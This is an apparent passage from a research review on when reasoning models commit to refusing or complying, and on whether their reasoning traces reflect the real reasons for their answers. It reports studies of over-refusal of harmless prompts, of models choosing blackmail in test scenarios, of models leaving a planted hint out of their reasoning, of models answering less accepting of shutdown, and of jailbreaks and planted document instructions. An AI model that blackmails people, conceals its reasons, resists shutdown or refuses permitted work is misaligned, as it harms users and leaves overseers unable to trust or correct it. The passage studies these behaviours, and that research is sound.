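Suppose the model refuses in 55% of runs after the first sentence, in 98% after the second, and in about 98% from then on. The commitment point is the end of the second sentence, because the outcome almost never changes after it.

The refusal share before a sentence is the average of the shares after each sentence the model might generate there. In this example, half of the possible second sentences might lead to refusal 98% of the time and the other half 12% of the time, which averages 55%. Outcomes must therefore become more predictable, on average, as a trace goes on. A researcher learns nothing about the model by finding that they do, but can learn something from how quickly it happens.

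Earlier researchers often edited traces by hand. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with using sentences the model generated itself, in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects, probably because they fitted the surrounding text.

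Deleting a sentence can also mislead, because the model may generate the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the trace. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Someone reading the original traces could easily have taken the survival statements as the motive.

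### Does the outcome depend on the trace?

If the prompt alone determined the outcome, it wouldn't matter which trace the model generated. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on four models in the May 2026 version of their study. They used 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, plus 500 more borderline prompts added for this test. Each model generated five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. A separate model, which didn't see the traces, scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

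The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores, first for all the answers to a prompt and then for answers that followed the same trace:

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

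Fixing the trace removed nearly all of the variation in GPT-OSS-20B, but half or less in the other three models. Some reduction would appear even if traces made no difference, because a set of five answers often misses a rare outcome that a set of 25 would include. If a model complied with a prompt in 10% of runs regardless of its trace, the average standard deviation would be about 0.28 for 25 answers and 0.17 for five, a reduction of 38%. For rarer outcomes, the reduction could reach about 60%. This effect therefore can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, but it could explain much of the reduction in the other models.

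When asked for help with identity theft, the distilled Llama model gave ten answers after each of five reasoning traces. It refused all ten times after three of the traces and complied all ten times after the other two. This split would be almost impossible if the trace didn't matter, so the prompt alone hadn't settled the outcome. But the test can't show where in the trace the decision was made, because a trace that ends by announcing a refusal will lead to one wherever the model decided.

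### Early and gradual commitment

To locate the decision, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the traces at each sentence and sampled ten continuations from each cut. They chose prompts for which the model refused after some traces and complied after others, but gave nearly the same answer every time after any given trace. They analysed 32 such prompts for each of two models.

In the distilled Llama model, most of the variation disappeared early in the trace, often after one sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it declined gradually. The researchers chose prompts in a way that ensured variation would start high and end near zero, so the finding is the difference in how it fell between those points.

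They then gave the distilled model opening sentences from its own traces and had it continue each one 15 times. After one opening the model refused every time, and after another with nearly the same meaning it complied almost every time. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model distilled from the same teacher. The researchers suggest that both models inherited the association between certain openings and certain outcomes.

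This is good evidence that the opening can decide the outcome, because the sentences came from the model's own traces and the researchers varied them while keeping the prompt fixed. It also shows that a long trace may involve little weighing of the request, since the distilled model could generate several hundred more tokens of apparent deliberation after an opening that had made the outcome nearly certain.

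Distillation, meaning training on another model's output, may not explain the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B is also larger, and OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies in its trace, which could itself spread the decision over more sentences. Prompts like these are also unusual for GPT-OSS-20B, because with an average standard deviation of 0.045, at most about a tenth of its prompts could have varied enough for the researchers to select them.

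### Predicting the outcome from the first token

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many prompts, record its activations (the numbers it computes at each token) at a chosen position, and label each run as a refusal or a compliance. They fit a simple formula that turns the activations into a refusal score, then test it on runs they didn't use to fit it.

Ri and colleagues made their first-token predictions with probes for four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They evaluated the probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen run that ended in refusal a higher score than one that ended in compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes reached 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless.

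A probe can accurately predict refusal before the model starts to reason, even when many outcomes are still open. Suppose a model always refuses 40 out of 100 prompts, always complies with another 40, and refuses the remaining 20 half of the time. The outcomes for those 20 would still be undecided when the trace began. Yet a probe that reads only which group a prompt belongs to would have an AUROC of 0.98 and a balanced accuracy of 90%, both higher than the figures that Ri and colleagues reported for harmful or harmless prompts separately.

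This removes much of the apparent conflict with the resampling results. Ri and colleagues measured prediction across thousands of prompts, many of which probably have predictable outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled only the prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. A probe can fail on all of those prompts and still predict well on average across the full set.

The probe may also be relying on features of the prompt that have little to do with a decision. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless prompts from one benchmark and 3% of those from another, so recognising a benchmark's style would help to predict the model's refusals. Ri and colleagues found that the first generated word predicted the outcome little or no better than chance, but they didn't run the same check on the words of the prompt.

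*Why2Speak* (2026) included that check in a study of models that decide whether to intervene. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the decision almost perfectly (0.997), compared with 0.621 from the prompt's text alone. With reasoning on, the activations before the trace predicted the decision little better than the text did. Prediction stayed near that level through most of the trace and reached 0.976 by the end. The result shows that a reasoning model's decision can't always be read at the start of the trace, although the study looked at decisions to intervene, not refusals.

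The probe may instead pick up what the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which a model discusses several candidates before choosing one. Just before the model named a candidate that it would later reject, a probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time. A probe for the final answer, at the same position, was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to identify than the next candidate. A successful probe may therefore have found either a settled decision or only the next few words.

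The refusal usually comes hundreds of tokens after the start of the trace, so the first-token probe can't just be detecting an apology that is about to appear. It might be detecting how the model is about to word its opening sentence. If that wording influences whether the model refuses, as it did in the distilled Llama model, the probe would predict refusals correctly even though the model had not yet decided to refuse.

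### What changes after the first fifth

Ri and colleagues also cut traces after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length. They generated eight traces for each prompt and sampled eight answers after each cut. If q is the share of refusals among those answers, their measure of disagreement is

4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. For all four models, the average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and it fell further at later ones.

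An average of 0.2 could mean that nearly every cut trace leads to the same outcome about 95% of the time. It could also mean that 77% of cut traces always lead to the same outcome, while the other 23% are equally likely to lead to either outcome. With eight answers per trace, that 23% would average 0.875. So even with a low overall average, the rest of the trace could matter a great deal on a minority of prompts.

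The measure also compares only answers that follow the same cut. Suppose a model always refuses if its reasoning is stopped at 20% of the trace and always complies if it finishes. Disagreement would be zero at both points, even though the later reasoning reversed the outcome. To check for such a reversal, a researcher has to compare the share of refusals at different cuts.

There is a further difference from the resampling that Yamaguchi and colleagues did. After a cut, they let the model finish its reasoning before it answered. Ri and colleagues closed the trace and made the model answer at once. The two methods can disagree in either direction:

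| If the model must answer now | If it can finish reasoning | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes refuses | Sometimes refuses | The outcome is open |
| Sometimes refuses | Always refuses | The outcome is predictable, but the remaining reasoning helps to produce it |
| Always refuses | Sometimes refuses | Later reasoning can overturn the refusal |
| Always refuses | Always refuses | The remaining reasoning doesn't affect the outcome |

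Resampling would be misleading in the second row. A model that carefully checks a request against a policy, and always concludes that it must refuse, would seem to have committed before its first token. But a predictable result doesn't mean that the decision was already made, just as someone who always gets 1,566 when working out 27 × 58 on paper doesn't necessarily know the answer before they start. Forced answers would be misleading in the third row, because they would make the decision look final when it wasn't. A researcher who wants to show that the rest of a trace is irrelevant needs both tests.

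### Apparent changes of mind

Some traces swing from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. Ri and colleagues looked for these swings in four traces for each of 500 prompts. Three language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neutral. The researchers then ended the trace before and after each swing, sampled 100 answers at each point, and compared the share of answers that were refusals.

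Only 15–34% of traces contained a swing. Depending on the model, 71–92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a swing did have a significant effect, it moved the answers in the same direction as the text 87–98% of the time.

These results give strong reason not to treat a wavering trace as a sign of a close decision, but they don't show that every statistically insignificant swing had no effect. With 100 answers on each side, a refusal share that starts near 50% has to shift by about 14 percentage points to reach significance. A swing might also change the reasoning that follows without changing the answer the model would give immediately, and closing the trace would hide that.

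Qwen3-8B averaged 1.2 swings per trace, of which 0.10 had a significant effect. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.32, of which 0.09 did. Counting words of doubt would therefore make Qwen3-8B look almost four times as indecisive, although the two models changed course about equally often. More than a quarter of GPT-OSS-20B's swings had a significant effect, which fits with the gradual commitment that Yamaguchi and colleagues found in that model.

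### Thinking on and off

Removing the trace is a more direct way to find out what it contributes. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with thinking off. The majority outcome was the same in both modes for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless.

Where the majority did change, no model improved on both kinds of prompt. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more, which reduced over-refusal and increased harmful compliance. GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more, with the opposite effects. In the drift-diffusion model, this pattern looks more like a change in the starting lean than wider boundaries, which should have reduced both errors.

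Comparing majorities can hide large changes. If a model refuses a prompt 55% of the time without thinking and 95% of the time with it, the majority response is refusal both times. The comparison can also exaggerate small changes, since a prompt that the model refuses about half the time may have a majority of either kind by chance. Ri and colleagues therefore also measured the change in the refusal rate and came to largely the same conclusion, with Phi-4-Reasoning a mild exception.

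So for most prompts in these tests, the models didn't need a trace to reach their usual outcome. This doesn't show that they ignored the trace when they had one. A student who can do a sum mentally may still rely on written steps and get the answer wrong if those steps contain a mistake. Giving a model different fixed traces for the same prompt tests for this reliance, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found a great deal of it on some prompts.

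### A refusal signal that drops late, or early

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that the refusal score of poorly aligned models drops late, which is surprising if outcomes are usually settled early. These models scored about as high as better-aligned ones until the last few tokens, around the marker that closes the reasoning.

The probe may have scored so high because of how the researchers trained it. They took examples of refusal from a set of harmful requests and examples of compliance from ordinary conversations. A probe could separate the two by detecting harmful topics, without detecting any tendency to refuse. This matters because the medical model in *What the model knows but does not say* registered safety concerns about requests that it went on to help with.

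The researchers also trained the probe only on activations from the final token of each example. Its score should predict refusal most reliably at that token, but it could partly reflect whether the model is about to write an apology. In the middle of a trace, the probe may respond more to the topic, so the drop could reflect a change in what the probe is measuring as well as a change in what the model is going to do.

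The rise in refusals when the researchers cut the reasoning short is harder to dismiss. It matches the third row of the table above, where the model would refuse if it had to answer early but complies if it finishes reasoning. For these models, some of the later reasoning or the step from reasoning to answer must affect whether the model refuses.

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families and found that the reasoning models' refusal signal dropped at the start of the trace. The signal was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful request. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the chat models but fell sharply in the reasoning models. Making the reasoning models start with a word or phrase about safety made harmful responses much less common, so the beginning of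 the trace had a causal effect on whether the models responded harmfully.

Both studies examined distilled DeepSeek models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but one found that refusal collapses at the first token and the other at the last few. Yang and colleagues measured refusal using a signal from the components of chat models that contribute most to it, whereas *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* used a classifier trained on the final tokens. We therefore can't infer when the model decides whether to refuse from the position of a drop unless we know what the signal represents at each point in the trace.

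The behavioural results don't conflict in the same way, because the outcome can be sensitive to changes at several points in the trace. A different beginning can change it, and so can ending the trace early.

### Commitment on problems with correct answers

The same model can also commit at different points on different tasks. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics, logic and science questions. They closed the trace after every sentence, had the model answer, and recorded its confidence. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that raised confidence the most.

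In GPT-OSS-20B, the biggest rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next biggest, so the answer tended to emerge suddenly. The boundary came after 43–68% of the trace in GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the task, but after only 13–23% in Google's Gemma 4. Much of the text after the boundary looked like rechecking that had little effect on the answer.

Ri and colleagues also closed traces and forced answers, and for GPT-OSS-20B they found little disagreement after just 20% of the trace. The difference probably comes largely from which cases each study included. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the model would have been wrong without reasoning and became much more confident with it, so the answer had to form during the trace. Ri and colleagues included every prompt, even those whose outcomes were obvious from the start.

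Scalena and colleagues tested their boundary by altering numbers in the traces of GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. This supports the idea that the earlier text matters more, but the comparison was uneven because the model had to answer immediately after the altered early text, while the altered later text followed an intact solution. When the researchers changed half of the numbers after the boundary, 28% of the answers changed, so the later text also had some effect.

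They also note that forcing an answer is itself an intervention, because the model might have gone on deliberating. Their boundary marks the answer the model would give if stopped there. For a safety decision, that might differ from its response after finishing the trace.

### From trace length to decision time

Suppose a model generates a trace of 1,000 tokens, and both kinds of test show that the outcome is settled by token 200. Only those 200 tokens could have affected the decision, so the trace length overstates the decision time by a factor of 5. The rest may contain repeated checks or a plan for the answer. In a distilled model that settles the outcome within a 25-token opening sentence, the same trace length would overstate the decision time by a factor of 40.

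The proportion of a trace that comes before the decision varies, so ranking decisions by trace length can get the order wrong. This is a bigger problem than every trace being too long by the same factor, which would preserve the order. For example, a 1,000-token trace that settles at token 200 involves a shorter decision than a 500-token trace that settles at token 400. Comparing models has the same problem. If the proportions that Scalena and colleagues found on other tasks also held for safety decisions, a 1,000-token trace would settle by token 230 in Gemma 4 but no earlier than token 430 in GPT-OSS-20B.

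Finding the commitment point in a single trace takes many runs. If a model refuses in all ten continuations from a cut, its true refusal rate could still be as low as 74%, because at that rate ten refusals in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is at least 95%, by the same standard, takes 59 refusals in a row. Testing a cut after every sentence of a 40-sentence trace would then take 2,360 continuations. Averages over many prompts need fewer runs per cut, so ten were enough for Yamaguchi and colleagues to see that one model generally committed earlier than another.

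A probe can reduce the computation needed to find commitment points once researchers have located them in enough traces to train it. Scalena and colleagues trained such probes on mathematics problems. Their probe for GPT-OSS-20B placed the boundary within two sentences of the correct position in 92% of traces, compared with only 62% for Gemma 4. Both probes were trained on data from forced answers, so a similar probe for refusals would need training data from full resampling as well. Otherwise it could indicate that a model had committed to refusing when the rest of the trace would still lead it to comply.

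## Experiments that lengthen, shorten or remove reasoning

Resampling lets the model determine the length of its trace, but in other experiments researchers set the length themselves and check whether the model's decisions get safer. The results conflict. Some models refused harmful requests more often when they did not reason, while others became harder to manipulate when they reasoned for longer. Several of these studies measured only one kind of error, so a model that had simply become more likely to refuse any request would have looked safer.

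### Removing the trace

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, closed the trace of five open models immediately after the prompt, which forced them to answer with no reasoning. The researchers used one set of plain harmful requests and another set that disguised harmful requests to get past safety training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives each score with the normal trace and then without it:

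| Model | Plain harmful requests refused | Disguised harmful requests refused | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 37% → 80% | 12% → 14% | 39% → 16% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 46% → 89% | 6% → 9% | 58% → 44% |
| s1.1-32B | 49% → 65% | 5% → 11% | 44% → 48% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89% → 99% | 28% → 89% | 72% → 41% |
| QwQ-32B | 95% → 98% | 11% → 60% | 73% → 48% |

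Four of these models started as ordinary chat models that refused about 95% of the plain requests, so an empty trace may partly restore their earlier refusal behavior. That can't be the full explanation, because the chat model behind R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused only 20% of the disguised requests, far below 89%.

More worryingly, the models may have become readier to refuse any prompt, which these scores can't show because they count only refusals of harmful ones. When Ri and colleagues switched thinking off, three of their four models tended to refuse more harmless prompts too. A safety score can miss a large increase in such refusals. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two kinds of safety training brought a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to a perfect safety score on directly stated harmful requests, but raised its over-refusal from 1.6% to 41% with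 one and 36% with the other.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced each trace with a summary by GPT-4o. OpenThinker-32B then refused 65% of the plain harmful requests, up from 46%. The summaries were shorter, but GPT-4o may also have left out or softened harmful details, so the shorter length may not explain the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues also compared reasoning lengths directly. R1-Distill-Llama-70B averaged 505 tokens on the plain requests where it did better than its chat version and 781 where it did worse, which they take as a sign that overlong reasoning may do harm. But a model does better on this test by refusing and worse by complying, so the extra tokens could simply be the model planning its answer.

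If reasoning can undo a sound first judgment, a developer might train the model to make its safety decision before the trace begins. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains models this way and tests them on a standard set of harmful requests and 500 ordinary ones. The trained models refused most of the harmful requests but still refused some of the ordinary ones, though relatively few. Unlike removing the trace, this training keeps the reasoning for tasks that need it.

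### Reasoning and standard models from the same family

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous draft under review, compares five reasoning models with standard models from the same families. In each of three rounds, every model received 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts that look suspicious. A model's score is the share of harmful prompts it refused minus the share of harmless prompts it refused. A model that makes no mistakes scores 1, and one that refuses everything scores 0.

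| Reasoning model / standard model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / DeepSeek V3 | 85% / 78% | 14% / 24% | +0.17 |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% / 75% | 4% / 3% | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% / 97% | 39% / 32% | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 89% / 95% | 46% / 31% | −0.22 |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% / 90% | 49% / 7% | −0.36 |

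On harmful prompts, o4-mini looks safer than GPT-4.1 Mini, but it also refused half of the harmless prompts. Which model is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. When the draft weighted harmful compliance nine times as heavily as over-refusal, the gap between the two models disappeared. The Qwen3 reasoning model did worse on both kinds of prompt, so it comes out behind under any weighting.

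The models in a pair can differ in training and size as well as reasoning, so the differences in their results aren't due to reasoning alone. The Qwen3 pair is the fairest comparison because both models come from the same base. The draft also capped responses from reasoning models at 4,000 tokens, including in this pair, so some of the longest traces may have been cut off before the model answered.

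Longer traces weren't associated with better decisions in the DeepSeek family either. A smaller model trained to imitate R1 wrote longer traces than R1 (an average of 4,729 characters, against 3,533), but it refused 65% of the harmful prompts while R1 refused 85%. Both refused 8% of the harmless ones. The draft attributes the difference to R1's reinforcement learning, but R1 is also about 20 times as large.

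For the draft, a language model also sorted 2,844 traces by how they treated the choice. Traces that treated it as an open question led to the right decision on 81% of harmful prompts and 81% of harmless ones. Traces that treated it as straightforward did so on 61% and 97%, which the draft calls a red flag. The models refused more often when they treated the choice as open, but they were hardly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.58 on the draft's own measure.

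In another of the draft's experiments, seven reasoning models were told to answer directly, but five kept reasoning. Of the two that complied, o4-mini scored 0.22, down from 0.45, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same as before. The draft suggests that o4-mini therefore depends on its reasoning and Gemini doesn't. But the scores of R1 and GPT-5 Mini fell by 0.22 and 0.28 even though both models kept reasoning. The instruction itself can evidently lower the score, so o4-mini's drop may have little to do with the missing reasoning trace.

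### A safety classifier that reasons first

Reasoning can help or hurt the same system depending on how many false alarms its users will accept. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning raised the model's average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. With reasoning, the model also wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts, which would be far too many for a service with millions of users.

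The researchers therefore made the classifier flag fewer texts, until it wrongly flagged at most 1% of the safe ones. It then caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts when it didn't reason, but only 13.8% when it did. If a platform received 10,000 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones, the classifier would wrongly flag about 100 safe messages either way, but it would catch 40 unsafe messages without reasoning and 14 with it.

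A stricter threshold works only if the classifier is less confident when it's wrong. After reasoning, it gave nearly every text a probability of being unsafe close to 0% or 100%, so it was as confident in its mistakes as in its correct labels. In one example, a user asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning moved on to scams and get-rich-quick schemes.

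Chegini and colleagues report that this probability rose steadily, on average, across the false alarms. Some of that rise comes from how the texts were selected, because a text counts as a false alarm only if its probability ends above 50%. But the selection doesn't explain why the probability came so close to certainty. The example shows how additional reasoning can strengthen a mistake, although a classifier, unlike a model making a safety decision, has no answer to plan.

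### Asking for more reasoning

The best evidence that longer reasoning helps models resist attacks comes from OpenAI. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) varied the amount of reasoning requested from o1-preview and o1-mini while an attacker tried to make them break a rule. Where the rule was clear, attacks often succeeded less frequently as reasoning increased, and in many cases they almost never succeeded at the highest levels.

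Forty human testers also tried to get harmful content from o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. Success took about 16 attempts at each of the middle three levels, so the improvement wasn't steady. When attackers could freely reword prompts about misuse, more reasoning brought no clear benefit. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity, since some rewordings produced questions that the model could reasonably answer. These tests counted only successful attacks, so they can't show whether the models also refused more harmless requests.

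Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set limits from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model reached the limit, they ended its reasoning and asked for the final answer. If it was about to stop early, they added "Wait," to keep it going.

The extra tokens hardly affected refusals of harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every token limit. Models did get better at ignoring instructions planted in a document, and QwQ-32B's success rate rose from about 35% to 75%. Harmful requests don't usually come with a rule for handling them, but the prompt in this test explicitly told the model not to follow planted instructions, so a longer trace gave it more chance to notice and apply that rule.

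Differences between models may also explain some of the conflict. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helped most when a model was already fairly resistant to attack. More reasoning would then mainly help models that had already learned the relevant rules.

More recent results suggest that many traces contain little deliberation for longer reasoning to extend. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scored the harmfulness of traces and answers from four models. Most traces stayed safe throughout, which the paper compares to a "rubber-stamp". When a trace turned harmful, the answer tended to become more harmful too, so the models rarely explored a dangerous idea and then rejected it.

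*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models' attitudes rather than their refusals. In one multiple-choice question, the model read that its developers had decided to unplug it and was asked how it felt. On questions like this, as reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers chose to focus on this test because its pattern was clear, while most of their other safety tests gave flat or noisy results. A model's answers about being unplugged are also weak evidence of which requests it will refuse.

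### Long by request and long by chance

Gema and colleagues also varied the requested reasoning length to test whether asking for more reasoning makes a model perform worse. To test separately whether the runs that happen to be long are worse, they sampled five responses to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest.

A model's longer responses can be less accurate even when requesting longer reasoning does not cause the same drop in accuracy. In one task, a question mentioned two objects, added irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many objects there were. With five such statements, R1's accuracy fell from 70% among its shortest responses to 30% among its longest. The researchers ranked each question's responses by length, so the longest responses did not come from harder questions. When they requested longer reasoning, accuracy did not fall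 like this.

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar contrast in their attack tests. More reasoning made the models more resistant on average, but at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length. They describe models getting stuck in unproductive loops. The comparison pooled different prompts, so harder prompts may also have produced some of the long runs.

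Invented figures show how both results can hold at once:

| Setting | Typical run | Failures in typical runs | Longest 5% of runs | Failures in the longest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 500 tokens | 20% | 2,000 tokens | 40% |
| High effort | 2,000 tokens | 5% | 8,000 tokens | 25% |

Raising the effort cuts the overall failure rate from 21% to 6%. Yet a response with a 2,000-token trace has a 40% chance of failure at low effort and a 5% chance at high effort. Someone who sees a 2,000-token trace therefore needs to know the effort level to judge the risk, even if they know that more reasoning helps on average.

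### Comparing runs at the same point

Suppose a model refuses a request after 300 tokens of reasoning at low effort and after 1,000 at high effort. The total lengths don't show whether the model reached its decision sooner at low effort, or whether both runs were equally far along at token 300 and the high-effort run went on to recheck its conclusion.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, compared runs at different reasoning efforts after the same number of tokens. They gave two GPT-OSS models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. They cut each high-effort run at the length where a low- or medium-effort run on the same question had finished, and recorded its leading answer at that point. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than those from the shortened high-effort runs.

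This comparison favored the lower-effort run because it was made at the point where that run stopped. The lower-effort run therefore always had a finished answer, while the high-effort run was usually still working, so the result doesn't show that the models reason better at lower effort. Carlon and colleagues therefore also compared all the runs at 512 tokens and separated the pairs by which run had finished. Most of the lower-effort advantage came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. When neither had finished, the differences were small and went both ways. High-effort runs could be more accurate if the researchers let them finish.

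Some controls change the reasoning itself. Telling Qwen3-14B its token limit and asking it to be concise shortened its traces by 12–17% without consistently improving its answers at matched points. A different instruction, to reason concisely and reach a usable answer early, raised accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points on one test. Among pairs of runs where neither had finished, the gain was still 2.7 points, so earlier stopping can't explain the whole gain.

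These experiments didn't involve safety, but the same comparison would work with refusals. A researcher could cut each high-effort trace at the point where the low-effort one ended and compare how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests. Including only pairs where both runs are unfinished would bias the results, because easy requests would tend to drop out first.

### How far the parallel with time pressure goes

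Setting a model's reasoning length resembles giving people a time limit, as in the cooperation experiments. Models are easier to test this way than people, because a researcher can run the same model on the same prompt at different reasoning lengths.

Noncompliance is still a problem, because five models kept reasoning after an instruction to stop, like the people who missed the time limit. Excluding these models is less damaging here, since the draft compared each model with itself rather than with a different group. But the remaining evidence then covers only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

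When a researcher cuts off a model's trace without warning, the model can't shorten its reasoning to fit, as a person who knows about a deadline can. The model may have just written out the user's excuse and been about to reject it, in which case the cut leaves the excuse as the last thing before the answer. Announcing the limit doesn't reliably help. When Carlon and colleagues made the announced limit 32 times as large, Qwen's median trace on science questions grew only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

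Researchers can force a model to reason for longer by adding "Wait," after it has decided to refuse, but this also hints that something is wrong with the decision. If the model then complies, the cause may be the hint rather than the extra reasoning.

Removing the trace also changes the format of the response. The model must either commit to a decision in the first words of its answer or reason within the answer, where its training may have taught it to write differently. Some models have seen few empty traces in training. The large losses on the general knowledge test suggest that an empty trace disrupts much more than the safety decision, so a model that refuses without a trace would not necessarily have decided to refuse at the start of a normal trace.

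### Why an average effect is not a diagnosis

Suppose a model complies with 30 of 100 harmful requests when it reasons and with 20 when it doesn't. The net increase is 10 compliances, but reasoning could have caused anywhere from 10 to 30. If the 20 requests are all among the 30, reasoning caused 10 compliances and prevented none. If the two groups don't overlap, it caused 30 and prevented 20. So for any one of the 30, the chance that the model would have refused without reasoning is between one third and 100%.

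The Qwen3 pair provides a real example, because the draft compared the two models' decisions prompt by prompt. Of 300 harmless prompts, the reasoning model refused 138 and the standard model refused 92. But the standard model also refused 65 of the 138 prompts that the reasoning model refused. If the standard model is a fair guide to what would have happened without reasoning, blaming reasoning for a particular over-refusal would have been wrong nearly half the time. The reasoning model also answered 27 harmless prompts that the standard model refused.

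Even an average effect near zero doesn't show that extra reasoning left individual decisions unchanged. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate stayed at about 70%, which could mean that the extra tokens never changed an outcome, or that they turned some refusals into compliance and just as many compliances into refusals.

Even if we knew that a model that complied with a harmful request would have refused it without reasoning, we still wouldn't know what went wrong in the trace. The model might have reasoned its way from refusing to complying over 2,000 tokens, or it might have committed to helping by chance in the first sentence and spent the rest planning the answer. Both traces would have the same length, and removing either one would have prevented the harm.

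## Trace length and concealed reasons

An investigator who wants to know why a model helped with a harmful request can read the reasoning trace, if the provider shows it. A 2,000-token trace is a better record than an 80-token one only if it is faithful, meaning that it includes the factors that influenced the answer. A model can generate three pages of sensible points about a request and leave out the detail that decided the outcome.

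### Planted hints

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, so researchers plant one. Chen and colleagues used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as an expert's opinion.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
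4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief.

The link between longer traces and omitted reasons doesn't mean that extra length makes a trace less faithful. A model that openly relies on an expert can stop after a sentence, while one that never mentions the expert has to find another argument for the same option. Hard questions could also produce the link if they lead to both longer traces and more omissions.

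Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models with longer traces weren't consistently more faithful. The three with the longest median traces averaged 69%, compared with 66% for the three with the shortest.

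These percentages depend heavily on the test and how it is scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% here, almost double its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as a mention. A second way of scoring the same traces raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%.

A companion paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compares lengths within nearly the same set of cases:

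| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Median trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 4,832 |
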